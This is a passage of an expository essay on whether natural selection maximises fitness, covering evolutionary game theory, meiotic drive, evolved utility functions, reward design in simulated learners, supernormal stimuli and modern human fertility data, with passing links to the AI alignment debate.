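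One of Grafen's examples is the hawk–dove game. Every individual has 5 offspring, plus or minus what it gains or loses in contests over a resource worth 2.5 offspring. Doves share the resource, and hawks take it from doves. When two hawks meet, they fight, and the loser has 5 fewer offspring. Hawks spread while they are rare, and the population settles at half hawks and half doves. Individuals then average 5.625 offspring, whereas a population of doves would average 6.25. Grafen's simulation keeps the population size constant, so average relative fitness is always 1. In the first generation of one run, selection changed this average by +0.0017 and the changed conditions by −0.0017, so it stayed the same even though selection was making hawks more common.

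Critics such as the mathematician Warren Ewens want to know the total change in average fitness and doubt that the partial change has much biological meaning. The prisoner's dilemma gives their doubt some support. The spread of defectors causes both the +0.25 and the −0.61, so it seems odd to attribute the gain to selection and the loss to the environment. Frank compares Fisher's approach to isolating the effect of gravity on a falling body, whose actual path also depends on friction, and sees no way to settle the dispute. We don't need to settle it to answer whether selection maximises average fitness, because both sides agree that average fitness can fall overall.

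### What is being counted?

Perhaps selection maximises something other than average fitness, such as the number of copies of a gene. Cannell (2023) judges evolutionary success roughly this way in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and concludes that humans are an enormous success. One reader answered with an example of two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than everyone else, but every copy of A makes the whole species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. A takes over and B disappears, even though B would have produced a larger population.

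Suppose, for example, that individuals are asexual and leave 1.2 surviving offspring each when nobody has A. As A spreads from 0% to 100% of the population, the number for non-carriers falls steadily to 0.8, but carriers always leave 5% more than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5% every generation, whether the population is growing or shrinking, and A goes from 1% to 99% in about 190 generations. The population stops growing when roughly 57% of its members have A. Once everyone has it, the average is 0.84 offspring and the population shrinks by 16% a generation until it dies out.

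Cannell objected that a gene could cut a population from a million to ten and still have the highest possible relative frequency if all ten carried it, which everybody would call a failure. It would be a failure for the species, but nothing in natural selection prevents it. If the last ten die as well, the gene's share is zero divided by zero, so relative frequency can't be used to rank extinction as the worst outcome. This is a good reason not to treat relative frequency as selection's goal, though it still determines whether A or B spreads.

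Cannell's better point is that selection also acts on larger units. If a species lives in many separate populations, those that A has ruined may die out, and neighbours without A may settle the empty land. But this can only hold A back if populations die out and are replaced fast enough relative to A's spread within them and migration between them, and populations usually turn over much more slowly than individuals. When this kind of selection does succeed, the result again depends on a share, this time of new populations founded by settlers without A.

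*Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) describes something like gene A in laboratory beakers of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The original cells float separately in the broth. Some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear in the mat and get the oxygen without making the glue. They multiply faster than their neighbours, and eventually the mat falls apart.

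### Genes that cheat at inheritance

In most animals and plants, an individual with two different versions of a gene passes each one to about half its offspring. Some versions are passed to more than half, an effect biologists call meiotic drive. For example, male mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype can pass it to 90% or more of their young, because the haplotype disables sperm that lack it.

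A driving gene can spread while harming its carriers. Suppose that a typical animal has ten offspring, so that an ordinary gene reaches five of them. A driving gene that cuts its carrier's offspring to six but gets into 90% of them reaches 5.4 on average, so it spreads when rare. If it does the same damage to animals with two copies, it eventually takes over the whole population. Its transmission advantage then disappears because no other versions of the gene are left, but every animal still has 40% fewer offspring than before.

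Sex chromosomes can cause extinction even faster. Hamilton showed in 1967 that if a Y chromosome gets into all of a male's offspring, so that he has only sons, it can spread until the population dies out for lack of females.

A gene on a different chromosome of the same mouse gains nothing from the drive but shares the harm, so selection favours versions of it that suppress the drive. Many species have evolved such suppressors, but they don't protect a species reliably, because each has to arise by mutation and may come too late. Nearly half of human DNA comes from mobile elements, stretches of DNA that copied themselves around the genome, although most can no longer do so.

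These genes fall outside Fisher's theorem. Price notes that the theorem assumes no selection among the sperm or eggs of a single parent, and Grafen restricts it to genes that follow the usual rules of inheritance. These genes also make it harder to say what an organism's fitness measures. What is good for one gene in a mouse is usually good for the rest, because they all depend on the same mouse having young, but what is good for a driving gene isn't good for the others.

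### Is fitness a measure or a target?

Some writers in the debate about AI go further and argue that selection never targeted fitness. They cite the peppered moth. In the early nineteenth century, nearly all peppered moths around Manchester were pale. Soot then blackened the trees, birds spotted pale moths more easily, and by the end of the century nearly all were dark. When the air got cleaner, pale moths took over again. On this view, selection favoured paleness, then darkness, then paleness again, and fitness is just the measure of how strongly it favoured each.

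A comparison with breeding makes the argument more persuasive. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 pale ones and 100 dark ones, and lets 80 of the pale ones and 40 of the dark ones breed. Pale moths now have twice the fitness of dark ones. The breeder was aiming for paleness, and it would be strange to say the aim was high fitness. The fitnesses only measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths. The numbers would be the same if the breeder did nothing and birds ate the other 80 moths. Whatever a process favours will turn out to have the higher fitness, so it seems empty to add that the process favoured fitness.

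The reply is that the rule stays the same while the traits that succeed under it change. A trick in Go may beat beginners and lose to experts, but the aim of the game is the same in both cases. Likewise, moth populations became darker or paler depending on which colour helped moths survive and breed.

We can test these views by changing the colour of the trees. If somebody paints all the bark black, the breeder will go on choosing pale moths, but birds in the wood will start to leave more dark ones. So although both processes produced the same numbers before the change, the breeder selects for a particular colour, while the colour favoured in the wood depends on the bark.

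Trade-offs are another test. Suppose a mutation makes a moth 10% more likely to escape birds but reduces the number of eggs it lays by 20%. We can't tell whether the mutation will spread from a list of favoured traits that includes both good camouflage and many eggs. We have to multiply the two effects, and since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, the mutation will disappear. That calculation needs a common measure for both effects, which is fitness. The reply therefore seems right about what natural selection favours.

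The sceptics are right, though, that "leave more copies than your rivals" only sums up what happens when birds eat the moths they can see. Nobody applies it to moths as a rule. Go defines winning before the game starts and in the same way for every player, but we can only find out what leaves more copies by looking at the particular animals, their rivals and the place they live. The useful facts for explaining moths' wings are about soot and birds. The same goes for desires. Caring for children or feeling jealous often helped our ancestors leave descendants, so the sceptics expect to find those motives in people today, rather than a general wish for fitness.

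### Do organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness?

Biologists who defend maximisation mostly mean that organisms look as if someone had designed them to maximise their own fitness, not that average fitness rises. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, treats Fisher's theorem as the formal basis for this view, and adds that organisms needn't achieve the goal perfectly.

The approach has had successes. The biologist Geoff Parker studied mating in dung flies. The longer a male mates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs and leaves him less time to find another female. Parker calculated that a male would fertilise the most eggs per minute if he mated for about 41 minutes, and the males he observed mated for about 36.

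Grafen wants to give this practice a mathematical basis in a project called formal Darwinism. One part describes how gene frequencies change, and another describes an optimisation problem, with a set of available strategies and a quantity to maximise. Grafen then proves links between the two. For instance, if every individual has the best available strategy, selection will not change gene frequencies, and none of the available alternatives would spread.

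The project also helps to identify the right measure of fitness. When animals live for several breeding seasons, it isn't obvious how to weigh survival this year against offspring this year. Grafen argues that Fisher's theorem justifies one way of combining them, because the theorem holds when fitness is defined that way.

Critics point out that such proofs don't establish which strategies were available to dung flies, or whether selection has had time to produce the best one. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four claims that people confuse. Each concerns either the direction of change or the point where change stops, and either the population's average fitness or each individual's. Birch argues that none of the claims entails any of the others and that each has serious problems.

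In the prisoner's dilemma, the population stops changing when everyone defects. Average fitness is then 1, although it would be 3 if everyone cooperated. But each individual is doing the best it can, since a lone cooperator among defectors would get 0.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows the reverse. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, people with no copies are more likely to get severe malaria, and people with two have a dangerous blood disease. Suppose their fitnesses are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Selection then stops changing the gene's frequency when one gene copy in nine is the sickle-cell version. Average fitness is 0.91, the highest that random mating allows. Yet only about 20% of people have the best combination, because two parents who have it pass it on to only half their children on average.

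The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared a population in this position to a streetcar at a temporary stop. A new mutation, such as one that put both versions on the same chromosome, could start the population evolving again.

Birch suggests looking for principles that hold only under certain conditions, then checking whether those conditions were met when a given trait evolved. This approach fits the examples. A dung fly's mating time is a good candidate for optimisation because it affects the fly's own success fairly simply, whereas a tree's height depends on what its neighbours do.

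The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks we can describe organisms as agents with goals only if their traits work together towards a single goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. A mouse mostly meets this condition, except where a driving gene is active. Okasha rejects the other common way of speaking, in which "mother nature" is the agent, because it suggests that evolution heads towards ever higher fitness and perfect organisms.

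Godfrey-Smith distrusts both. He calls thinking of evolution as a contest between parties with agendas "something of a trap", because it is so appealing that people struggle to stop. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of biologists it had misled, and Veit tries to supply some. Biologists called the glueless *Pseudomonas* cells "cheats", which made them sound like a problem for evolving groups to eliminate. But these cells can leave a doomed mat and found new ones. In one experiment, groups did better when the cheats seeded the next mats than when researchers removed them.

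This striking result is weak evidence that the word held anyone back, because nobody knows how soon biologists would have thought of the idea without the word. Talk of agents has also helped biologists make discoveries, including much of the theory of selfish genes.

Selection has a fixed criterion only in the sense that a variant spreads if it leaves more copies than its rivals, which was as true of the first bacteria as it is of people. Which traits achieve this depends on the surroundings and on the rivals, and in the bacteria that make toxins the advantage cycles from one strain to another. Selection therefore doesn't move populations towards some general level of fitness. Success by this rule needn't benefit the population either, since variants that outcompete their rivals can keep spreading until the whole population dies out.

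## Why would selection build a creature that wants things other than fitness?

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments, such as the human liking for sugar. Our ancestors often went short of calories, and those who liked sweet food tended to eat better and leave more children. Their descendants inherited the liking, which works the same way whether the sugar comes from a wild apple or a tub of ice cream. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, compares taste buds to a screwdriver in the essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. A screwdriver made for cross-head screws doesn't change shape when someone tries it on a slotted one, even though its designer meant it to turn screws.

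Sweetness is a proxy, something an agent pursues that used to correlate with what selection favours. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, most things that animals and people want are proxies.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had flown south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a cold front had just come through. Another is that warblers eat insects, and warblers that stayed for the winter starved. Mayr called the weather and the bird's response to it proximate causes, and the past advantage of leaving an ultimate cause. The two answers are compatible because each explains something the other leaves out.

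Desires are proximate causes. The past effect on reproduction that explains a bird's urge to feed its chicks is an ultimate one.

Some readers object that Tooby and Cosmides draw a false contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, but that was how it pursued good positions. Perhaps organisms likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations. An animal that does badly in a strange environment would then still have fitness as its goal, but mistaken expectations about how to achieve it.

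Changed environments let us test whether people want things only as a means to fitness. If people liked sugar only because they expected it to help them reproduce, they would stop liking it once they learned that it no longer does. But a dieter who understands nutrition still wants ice cream, and a diet drink still tastes sweet to someone who knows it has no calories. A mistaken belief about what helps reproduction therefore can't fully explain the desire.

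Deep Blue better supports the view that an evolved agent's goals can differ from what selection favours. It couldn't calculate to the end of most games, so it scored the positions it could foresee by which pieces were left and where they stood. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares these scores to an animal's likes and dislikes. If someone changed the rules so that the first player to lose every piece won, Deep Blue would keep protecting its queen until its programmers rewrote the scores.

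The objection is right that animals often behave as if they were maximising fitness. When conditions resemble those of the past, biologists can predict behaviour well by assuming that they are, as with the dung flies that mated for nearly the optimal time. The harder problem is that an animal that successfully maximised its fitness would, by definition, leave more offspring than one that pursued proxies, so we might expect selection to have produced fitness maximisers.

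### Why wanting fitness directly works badly

In another essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that an animal without a separate drive to eat would still eat if it wanted to reproduce and knew that starving would prevent this. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) prove something similar in *Information, evolution and utility*. In their model, an agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world does best if it cares only about its number of descendants. But an agent would have to know a great deal to meet this condition.

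A creature could hardly learn from experience which actions raise its fitness, because it has few offspring and the results come late. Suppose that eating one root rather than another raises a child's chance of reaching adulthood from 50% to 55%. A mother raises three children on each root, then prefers whichever root did better and tosses a coin if they tie. She will pick the better root only about 55% of the time. To be right nine times out of ten, she would need to raise about 330 children on each. She would also have to wait some fifteen years for each result, by which time most of her childbearing years would be over.

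Now suppose she is comparing two places to look for food, one of which fills her stomach 55% of the time and the other 50%. The statistics are the same, but at two meals a day she can visit each place 330 times in eleven months. Over fifty years she will eat 36,500 meals and perhaps give birth six times, so a reward attached to meals gives her about 6,000 times as many chances to learn as one attached to births. Animals do learn well from such rewards. In an experiment Robson describes, great tits, a common European songbird, had to find out which of two feeding places gave more food. They came within 5% of the most food that any strategy could have obtained.

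Robson calls the shortage of births a small sample problem. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate it with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual tries each option once and then commits to the one that gave more offspring, or tosses a coin if they gave the same. The chance of committing to A is

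$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\left(2\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\right) = \tfrac23 .$$

Individuals born with a preference for A always choose it and average 5/3 offspring. Ignoring the trials themselves, experimenters average 14/9, because a third of them end up with B. Those born preferring A therefore have about 7% more offspring than experimenters in each generation. Starting from equal numbers, they make up 97% of the population after fifty generations. No individual has enough children to work out that A is better, but the preference spreads because its carriers have more offspring on average over thousands of lives.

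Causes are also hard to trace. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. The chance depends on the age and health of both partners, and the birth comes nine months later, after many other events that might have caused it. Experience is misleading about some dangers. After many years of plentiful food, eating more than one wants seems unnecessary, but a famine may still come next year.

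Selection can adjust a taste far more easily than it could build in knowledge of nutrition. People do seem to be born with some knowledge of grammar, but Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, whereas even today's incomplete knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and carrots are good for them, the liking spreads without anyone's brain having to represent the chemistry of vitamin A, however complicated it may be.

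Even an agent that had the facts would need time and energy to reason from them. Human brains use an unusually large share of the body's energy, and babies' large heads make childbirth dangerous. An animal that first calculated how a nearby snake would affect its number of grandchildren would do worse than one that froze immediately.

Evolved agents also pursue proxies for fitness because of the order in which their abilities evolved. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that brains learned from rewards such as food for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. A human programmer might have replaced those likes with the single goal of fitness and a list of facts about how to achieve it. Selection would have needed many changes at once to do this, and an animal that lost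 its appetite before it acquired the facts would have starved.

### Models of evolved utility

Economists have modelled these points by letting selection determine an agent's utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. They often use an idea of Ken Binmore's and describe "nature" as an employer and the animal as an employee. An employer who can't watch the shop floor sets the employee's bonus and leaves the daily decisions to the employee. Similarly, selection shapes desires over many generations, and the animal decides how to satisfy them. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* connects this analogy to Mayr's distinction, since the rewards are proximate and the number of offspring is ultimate. The employer is a metaphor for the long-run result of selection among agents with different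 desires.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) uses a two-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of food. It doesn't know how much each tends to yield, but sees how much it gets each time. The yields are new in every lifetime, so natural selection can't build in knowledge of them, but it can shape how much the agent enjoys each amount of food, which is the agent's utility function. Robson shows that if enjoyment matches the rate at which each amount produces offspring, a simple rule of thumb leads to the highest expected number of offspring, without the agent needing beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that achieves this for all possible yields must treat amounts of food as if it had this utility function.

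This explains why an animal might enjoy food, but not why an animal that also understood how food leads to offspring would go on wanting it for its own sake. Rayo and Robson (2012) address this in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. In their model, the agent has local information, such as where the prey is today. Nature has information about what has held for a very long time, such as the value of fatty food, but can't pass it to the agent and can only set the agent's utility function. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent will choose as well as if it had all the information, if its utility is the number of offspring plus a separate term for the action itself.

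A simple case shows how the extra term works. Suppose that local conditions suggest eating 3 units of food, and that the risk of famine, about which the agent knows nothing, makes it best to eat 1 unit more. Fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best amount. An agent that cared only about offspring would eat 3 units. If each unit eaten also gives it 2 points of pleasure, it chooses the amount $x$ that maximises

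$$-(x-3)^2 + 2x,$$

which is 4 units. As far as the agent can tell, it is giving up some expected offspring for the sake of food, yet it ends up with more offspring than if it hadn't. Offspring needn't appear in the utility function at all, because the same choices follow from one that depends only on the action and the conditions.

Samuelson and Swinkels assume a clumsier agent. It can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food it has come across. Success, meaning survival and reproduction, has probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. The agent receives an imperfect signal about each probability, but has to interpret every signal by the same rule, even if some are much more reliable than others. Nature can set the utility of success, which we can fix at 1, and a utility $y$ for the act of accepting. If $\delta$ is the agent's estimate of $p-q$, it accepts whenever $y+\delta>0$.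 The best value of $y$ satisfies

$$E[\,p-q \mid \delta=-y\,]=0 .$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. It should care about success alone ($y=0$) only if its estimates are right on average when it sees no difference between the options.

In one example, the agent succeeds with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. Here $q$ is always 1/3, and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent perceives $p$ perfectly, but its signal about $q$ is pure noise, also between 0 and 1. When the two signals are equal, $p$ averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/6 even though the agent sees no difference. When the signal for $p$ is higher by $\delta$, the expected advantage of accepting is $1/6+\delta/2$, so the best value of $y$, the strength of the agent's liking for accepting, is 1/3. An agent that cares only about success succeeds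 50% of the time, and one that also has this liking succeeds 52.5% of the time. With perfect information, an agent would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the liking makes up for part of the agent's ignorance.

How much we like something should therefore depend on both how valuable it is and how badly we would otherwise misjudge it. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to cough after swallowing water the wrong way at a dinner party. We are unlikely to have good reasons to overrule this urge, and it is almost impossible to resist.

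They use the same idea to explain temptation. A hunter knows a lot about how dangerous today's hunt will be, but little about whether it is wise to pass up a steak that is already on the fire. It can therefore be useful for the sight of an uneaten steak to be unpleasant, because that pushes the hunter to eat what is there without making a dangerous hunt more attractive. As a result, a person is happy to leave the cashews in the pantry but can't ignore them on the table. On this account, some inner conflict would have been useful even in the environment where it evolved.

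In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005), Rayo and Becker assume that people want proxies for fitness such as health, wealth and sex, and ask how happiness should depend on them. Their agent knows its surroundings and the likely results of each action. But its happiness can only vary between a minimum and a maximum, and the agent can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness is nearly the same. Natural selection can set how happy each result makes the agent.

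Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the agent doesn't notice differences smaller than 0.05. It can gather fruit in two places, which yield 50 and 52 pieces on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 pieces, average happiness differs by only 0.02 between the places, and the agent can't choose between them. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 51 pieces, average happiness is 0.42 in one place and 0.58 in the other, so the agent can tell which is better. Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is best, and that the jump should be close to the amount the agent could expect to gather if it chose well.

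When fruit becomes more plentiful, the amount at which happiness jumps has to rise, so the agent gets used to its success and needs more to be happy. Its neighbours' harvests are also evidence of how much it could gather, so it has a reason to compare itself with them. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) offers a related explanation of why people overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

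These models show that proxies can serve fitness better than a direct desire for it, but they are weaker evidence about what actually evolved. Each assumes that selection found the utility function that would do best. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that an agent's success doesn't depend on what others in the population do, which is often false, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* criticises Robson's scenarios for neglecting other work on evolution, and suggests that people may instead rely on many specialised mechanisms and quick rules of thumb, with no overall utility function. If so, the models would be wrong in their details, but human minds would be even further from simply wanting fitness.

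### Simulated learners

Computer scientists have tested the same idea with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward that the learner pursues from the fitness by which they judge it. For a given learner and a range of environments, they search for

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; E[F(h_r)],$$

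where $h_r$ is the history of a lifetime spent learning from reward function $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The learner never sees $F$.

One of the creatures Singh and colleagues simulated lives on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature can't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward, which depended on hunger alone, also penalised thirst. The best function overall gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. If the thirst penalty was too large, the creature spent so much time drinking that it ate less.

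In principle, the creature could have learned from hunger alone that it needed to drink. But a lifetime is short, and a dislike of thirst saves it from having to discover this for itself. Water is in different places in different environments, so the creature still has to learn where to find it.

A later paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes a more dramatic case. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model wrongly assumes that what the bird can see at the moment is all that matters. After finding a worm somewhere, it therefore expects more worms there. Over 10,000 steps, the average results were:

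| What the bird finds rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating worms | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating worms, and doing what it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

The bird that wanted only what counted towards its fitness usually got stuck and did far worse than one that wandered without wanting anything. In the best reward function, novelty had a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. But the bird still needed to like worms a little, or it would rarely have eaten the ones it found.

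Real animals also explore for the sake of exploring. Singh and colleagues mention hungry rats that explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to like it through being fed, and animals' interest in exploring doesn't fade when it stops leading to food. Both facts are evidence against psychologists' earlier view that animals learned to like exploring because it had led to food.

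The best reward function unsurprisingly did at least as well as the fitness-based one, because the search included both. The experiments show how large the difference can be, and that it depends on the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues note that with enough time in a stable world and a suitable learning method, a simple fitness-based reward would lead to the fittest behaviour. They also chose worlds and learners that would show the effect clearly, so the 400-fold difference is weak evidence of how much curiosity helps an actual bird.

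Singh and colleagues tested reward functions one after another, but in 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let similar functions evolve without scoring the creatures. Their simulated creatures ate plants, avoided predators and reproduced when they had stored enough energy. Each one inherited two neural networks. The first evaluated the creature's situation and stayed the same for life. The second controlled its actions and learned from whether that evaluation improved. Populations that could both evolve and learn tended to last longer than those that could do only one.

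In one long-lived population, selection at first preserved the genes that made creatures like plants, because creatures that liked plants learned to approach them. Later generations approached plants from birth. Selection then mostly preserved the genes for approaching plants, and the genes for liking them were freer to change. This suggests that selection keeps a desire in line with fitness only while the desire affects what the animal does.

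### Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary traps

Proxies work as long as they correlate with what selection favours. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with beer bottles. The males fly in search of females, which are large, brown and shiny, with small dimples on their wing cases. The discarded bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass, and were much larger than any female. Males that found a bottle stayed on it, and ants attacked one male as it tried to mate.

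A supernormal stimulus is one that triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus does. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied several. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill, and Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

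Responses like these can evolve because selection acts only on differences that affect reproduction. Before people left bottles in the bush, a male beetle that preferred ever larger and shinier females reproduced just as successfully as one whose preference stopped at a realistic size. Selection could not favour the more precise preference because no beetle had yet met anything that would make the two males behave differently.

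A cue can also mislead an animal without being exaggerated. Ecologists call it an evolutionary trap when a change in the environment makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals to harmful choices. Mayflies, for instance, find water by the way its surface polarises light, a response that evolved before there were roads. Dry asphalt polarises light similarly, so some mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die.

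*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* calls ice cream a superstimulus because it contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. The essay adds that eating too much chocolate makes people fat and leaves them with fewer dates and children. Whether or not this is true on average, people who like chocolate for its taste want something other than fitness.

People also differ from the beetles because they can learn what has gone wrong. As far as anyone can tell, a beetle on a bottle doesn't know that it isn't mating. Someone who eats ice cream or has sex using contraception usually knows what the act will and won't lead to, and still wants to do it.

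### Many desires instead of one

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that selection for a single goal, fitness, gave humans many separate desires. Animals had no concept of inclusive fitness, but selection could attach rewards to things that correlated with it. Over time, animals evolved rewards for eating, building nests, driving off competitors and helping siblings. Humans also enjoy discovering things, winning arguments and having strong alliances.

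These proxies became ends in themselves because their rewards don't depend on reproduction. An apple tastes good at once, whether or not its calories help someone have a child. A person who plans how to get more apples is therefore planning for the taste, or for relief from hunger. People likewise want love and friendship for their own sake.

The thousand is a figure of speech. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham listed 26 kinds of simple pleasures and pains, and Rayo and Robson doubt that all of them are ends. Bentham counted wealth as a simple pleasure, for example, but defended the choice by pointing to what money can buy. We also learn many particular desires that no gene needs to specify, such as a wish to play the cello. We don't know how many of our ends are inherited and how many we build out of others, and *Thou Art Godshatter* offers no way to find out.

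Yudkowsky's account agrees with the models and simulations on the main point, that a creature with limited knowledge does better with several rewards than with one distant goal. It also explains why our desires conflict. In the simulated bird, selection based on the number of worms eaten would set how much the bird values novelty relative to food. In our ancestors, selection roughly set how much they valued rest relative to status or the company of children, according to how each affected reproduction at the time. A parent deciding whether to take a demanding job still has all these desires, but their strengths reflect conditions that may have disappeared long ago.

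## How far do people in fact depart from reproductive fitness?

Nearly everyone aims at something other than reproductive fitness, but people could still come close to it by wanting as many children as they can raise, or by acting as if they did. Surveys of how many children people want are evidence about the first possibility, and birth statistics about the second.

### How many children people want

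The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries for UNFPA's *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025). The countries ranged from South Korea, with the lowest fertility, to Nigeria, with the highest, and in all of them the most common wish was for two children. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would want more children where they could raise more, so they would hardly settle on the same small number everywhere. (An online survey probably misses many of the poorest people, who may want larger families.)

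Many people don't have the number of children they want. In UNFPA's survey, 31% of respondents aged 50 and over had fewer children than they would ideally have chosen, 12% had more and 38% had their ideal number. Low birth rates therefore make people's aims look somewhat further from fitness than they are. The survey also asked people who had or wanted children what had led, or would lead, them to have fewer than they wished. The most common answer was money (39%), followed by unemployment or insecure work (21%), and 14% mentioned the lack of a suitable partner. In rich countries, though, parents who say they can't afford a third child could usually feed one but couldn't pay for the housing and education they want for each child, and that standard is itself one of their aims.

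Large families are equally poor evidence that people want many descendants. UNFPA interviewed three generations of a family in the Indian state of Bihar. Saraswati Devi, aged 64, had five sons by the time she was 30. She knew nothing about contraception, her mother-in-law insisted that she keep having children, and she says she would have fewer if she could start again. Her daughter-in-law Anita wanted one or two children but had six, because her husband and mother-in-law wanted more. Anita's daughter Pooja, a 26-year-old graduate, plans to stop at two. The women's wishes seem to have changed much less over the three generations than their behaviour did.

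Some people want no children at all. In a 2022 survey in Michigan, 22% of adults neither had children nor wanted any.

### How many they have

A country's fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed as they are. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) reports a global rate of 2.2 in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s. Where few people die young, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. More than two-thirds of the world's people live in countries below that level, and the rate is below 1 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

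The United Nations expected world fertility to fall to 2.1 births per woman in 2050, but Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick argue in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that it has probably fallen below the replacement rate already. One reason for the difference is that more people die young in poor countries, which puts the world's replacement rate nearer 2.2, as Aris explains in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). Another is that births in 37 countries have recently fallen 9.3% short of the United Nations' projections.

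Birth rates for a single year can exaggerate a decline if women are having children later. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore looked at how many children women born around the same time had over their whole lives. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. More people are staying childless, and parents are having smaller families.

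Contraception makes this much easier. The number of people using modern methods rose from 552 million in 1994 to 871 million in 2024, according to a United Nations (2025) policy brief. But using contraception doesn't necessarily lower fitness, since a woman may put off a birth and have just as many children later. As with the couple who adopt, whether it lowers fitness depends on what else the person could have done.

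For most of history the human population barely grew, so the average woman had only slightly more than two children who lived to become parents themselves. Having two children today is not unusual by that measure. But earlier parents had more babies and lost many of them, whereas a couple who stop at two today could often raise several more. For example, married women among the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected birth control, averaged about ten children in the first half of the twentieth century.

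Sperm donation greatly widens the gap between the number of children most men have and the number they could have. Donating takes a few hours, and other people bring up the child. In Britain, one donor can help create up to ten families, and a donor who ignores such limits can father far more children. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutchman who had fathered at least 550 to stop donating. A man who cared only about leaving descendants would be eager to donate, yet clinics have to advertise for donors. Women's reluctance to donate eggs is weaker evidence that people don't pursue reproductive fitness, because egg donation requires hormone injections and a minor operation. Nobody's ancestors gained descendants through a clinic, which may be why people have no urge to donate.

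### Fewer children, better provided for

Small families might still serve fitness if parents with fewer children can do more for each. Suppose that the children in a family share a fixed amount of food, so that each of $n$ children has a chance of $1-0.1n$ of growing up. The expected number of survivors is

$$n(1-0.1n),$$

which is highest at five births, with 2.5 survivors. A mother who has eight babies ends up with only 1.6. Stopping at five is therefore not a departure in conduct, even though she could have had more.

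*When fecundity does not equal fitness* describes a similar pattern in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, where the law required clergymen to keep accurate records of their parishioners' families. Mothers in landless families gained less and less from each additional birth, because fewer of their children survived to have children of their own. Landowning mothers did not see this decline.

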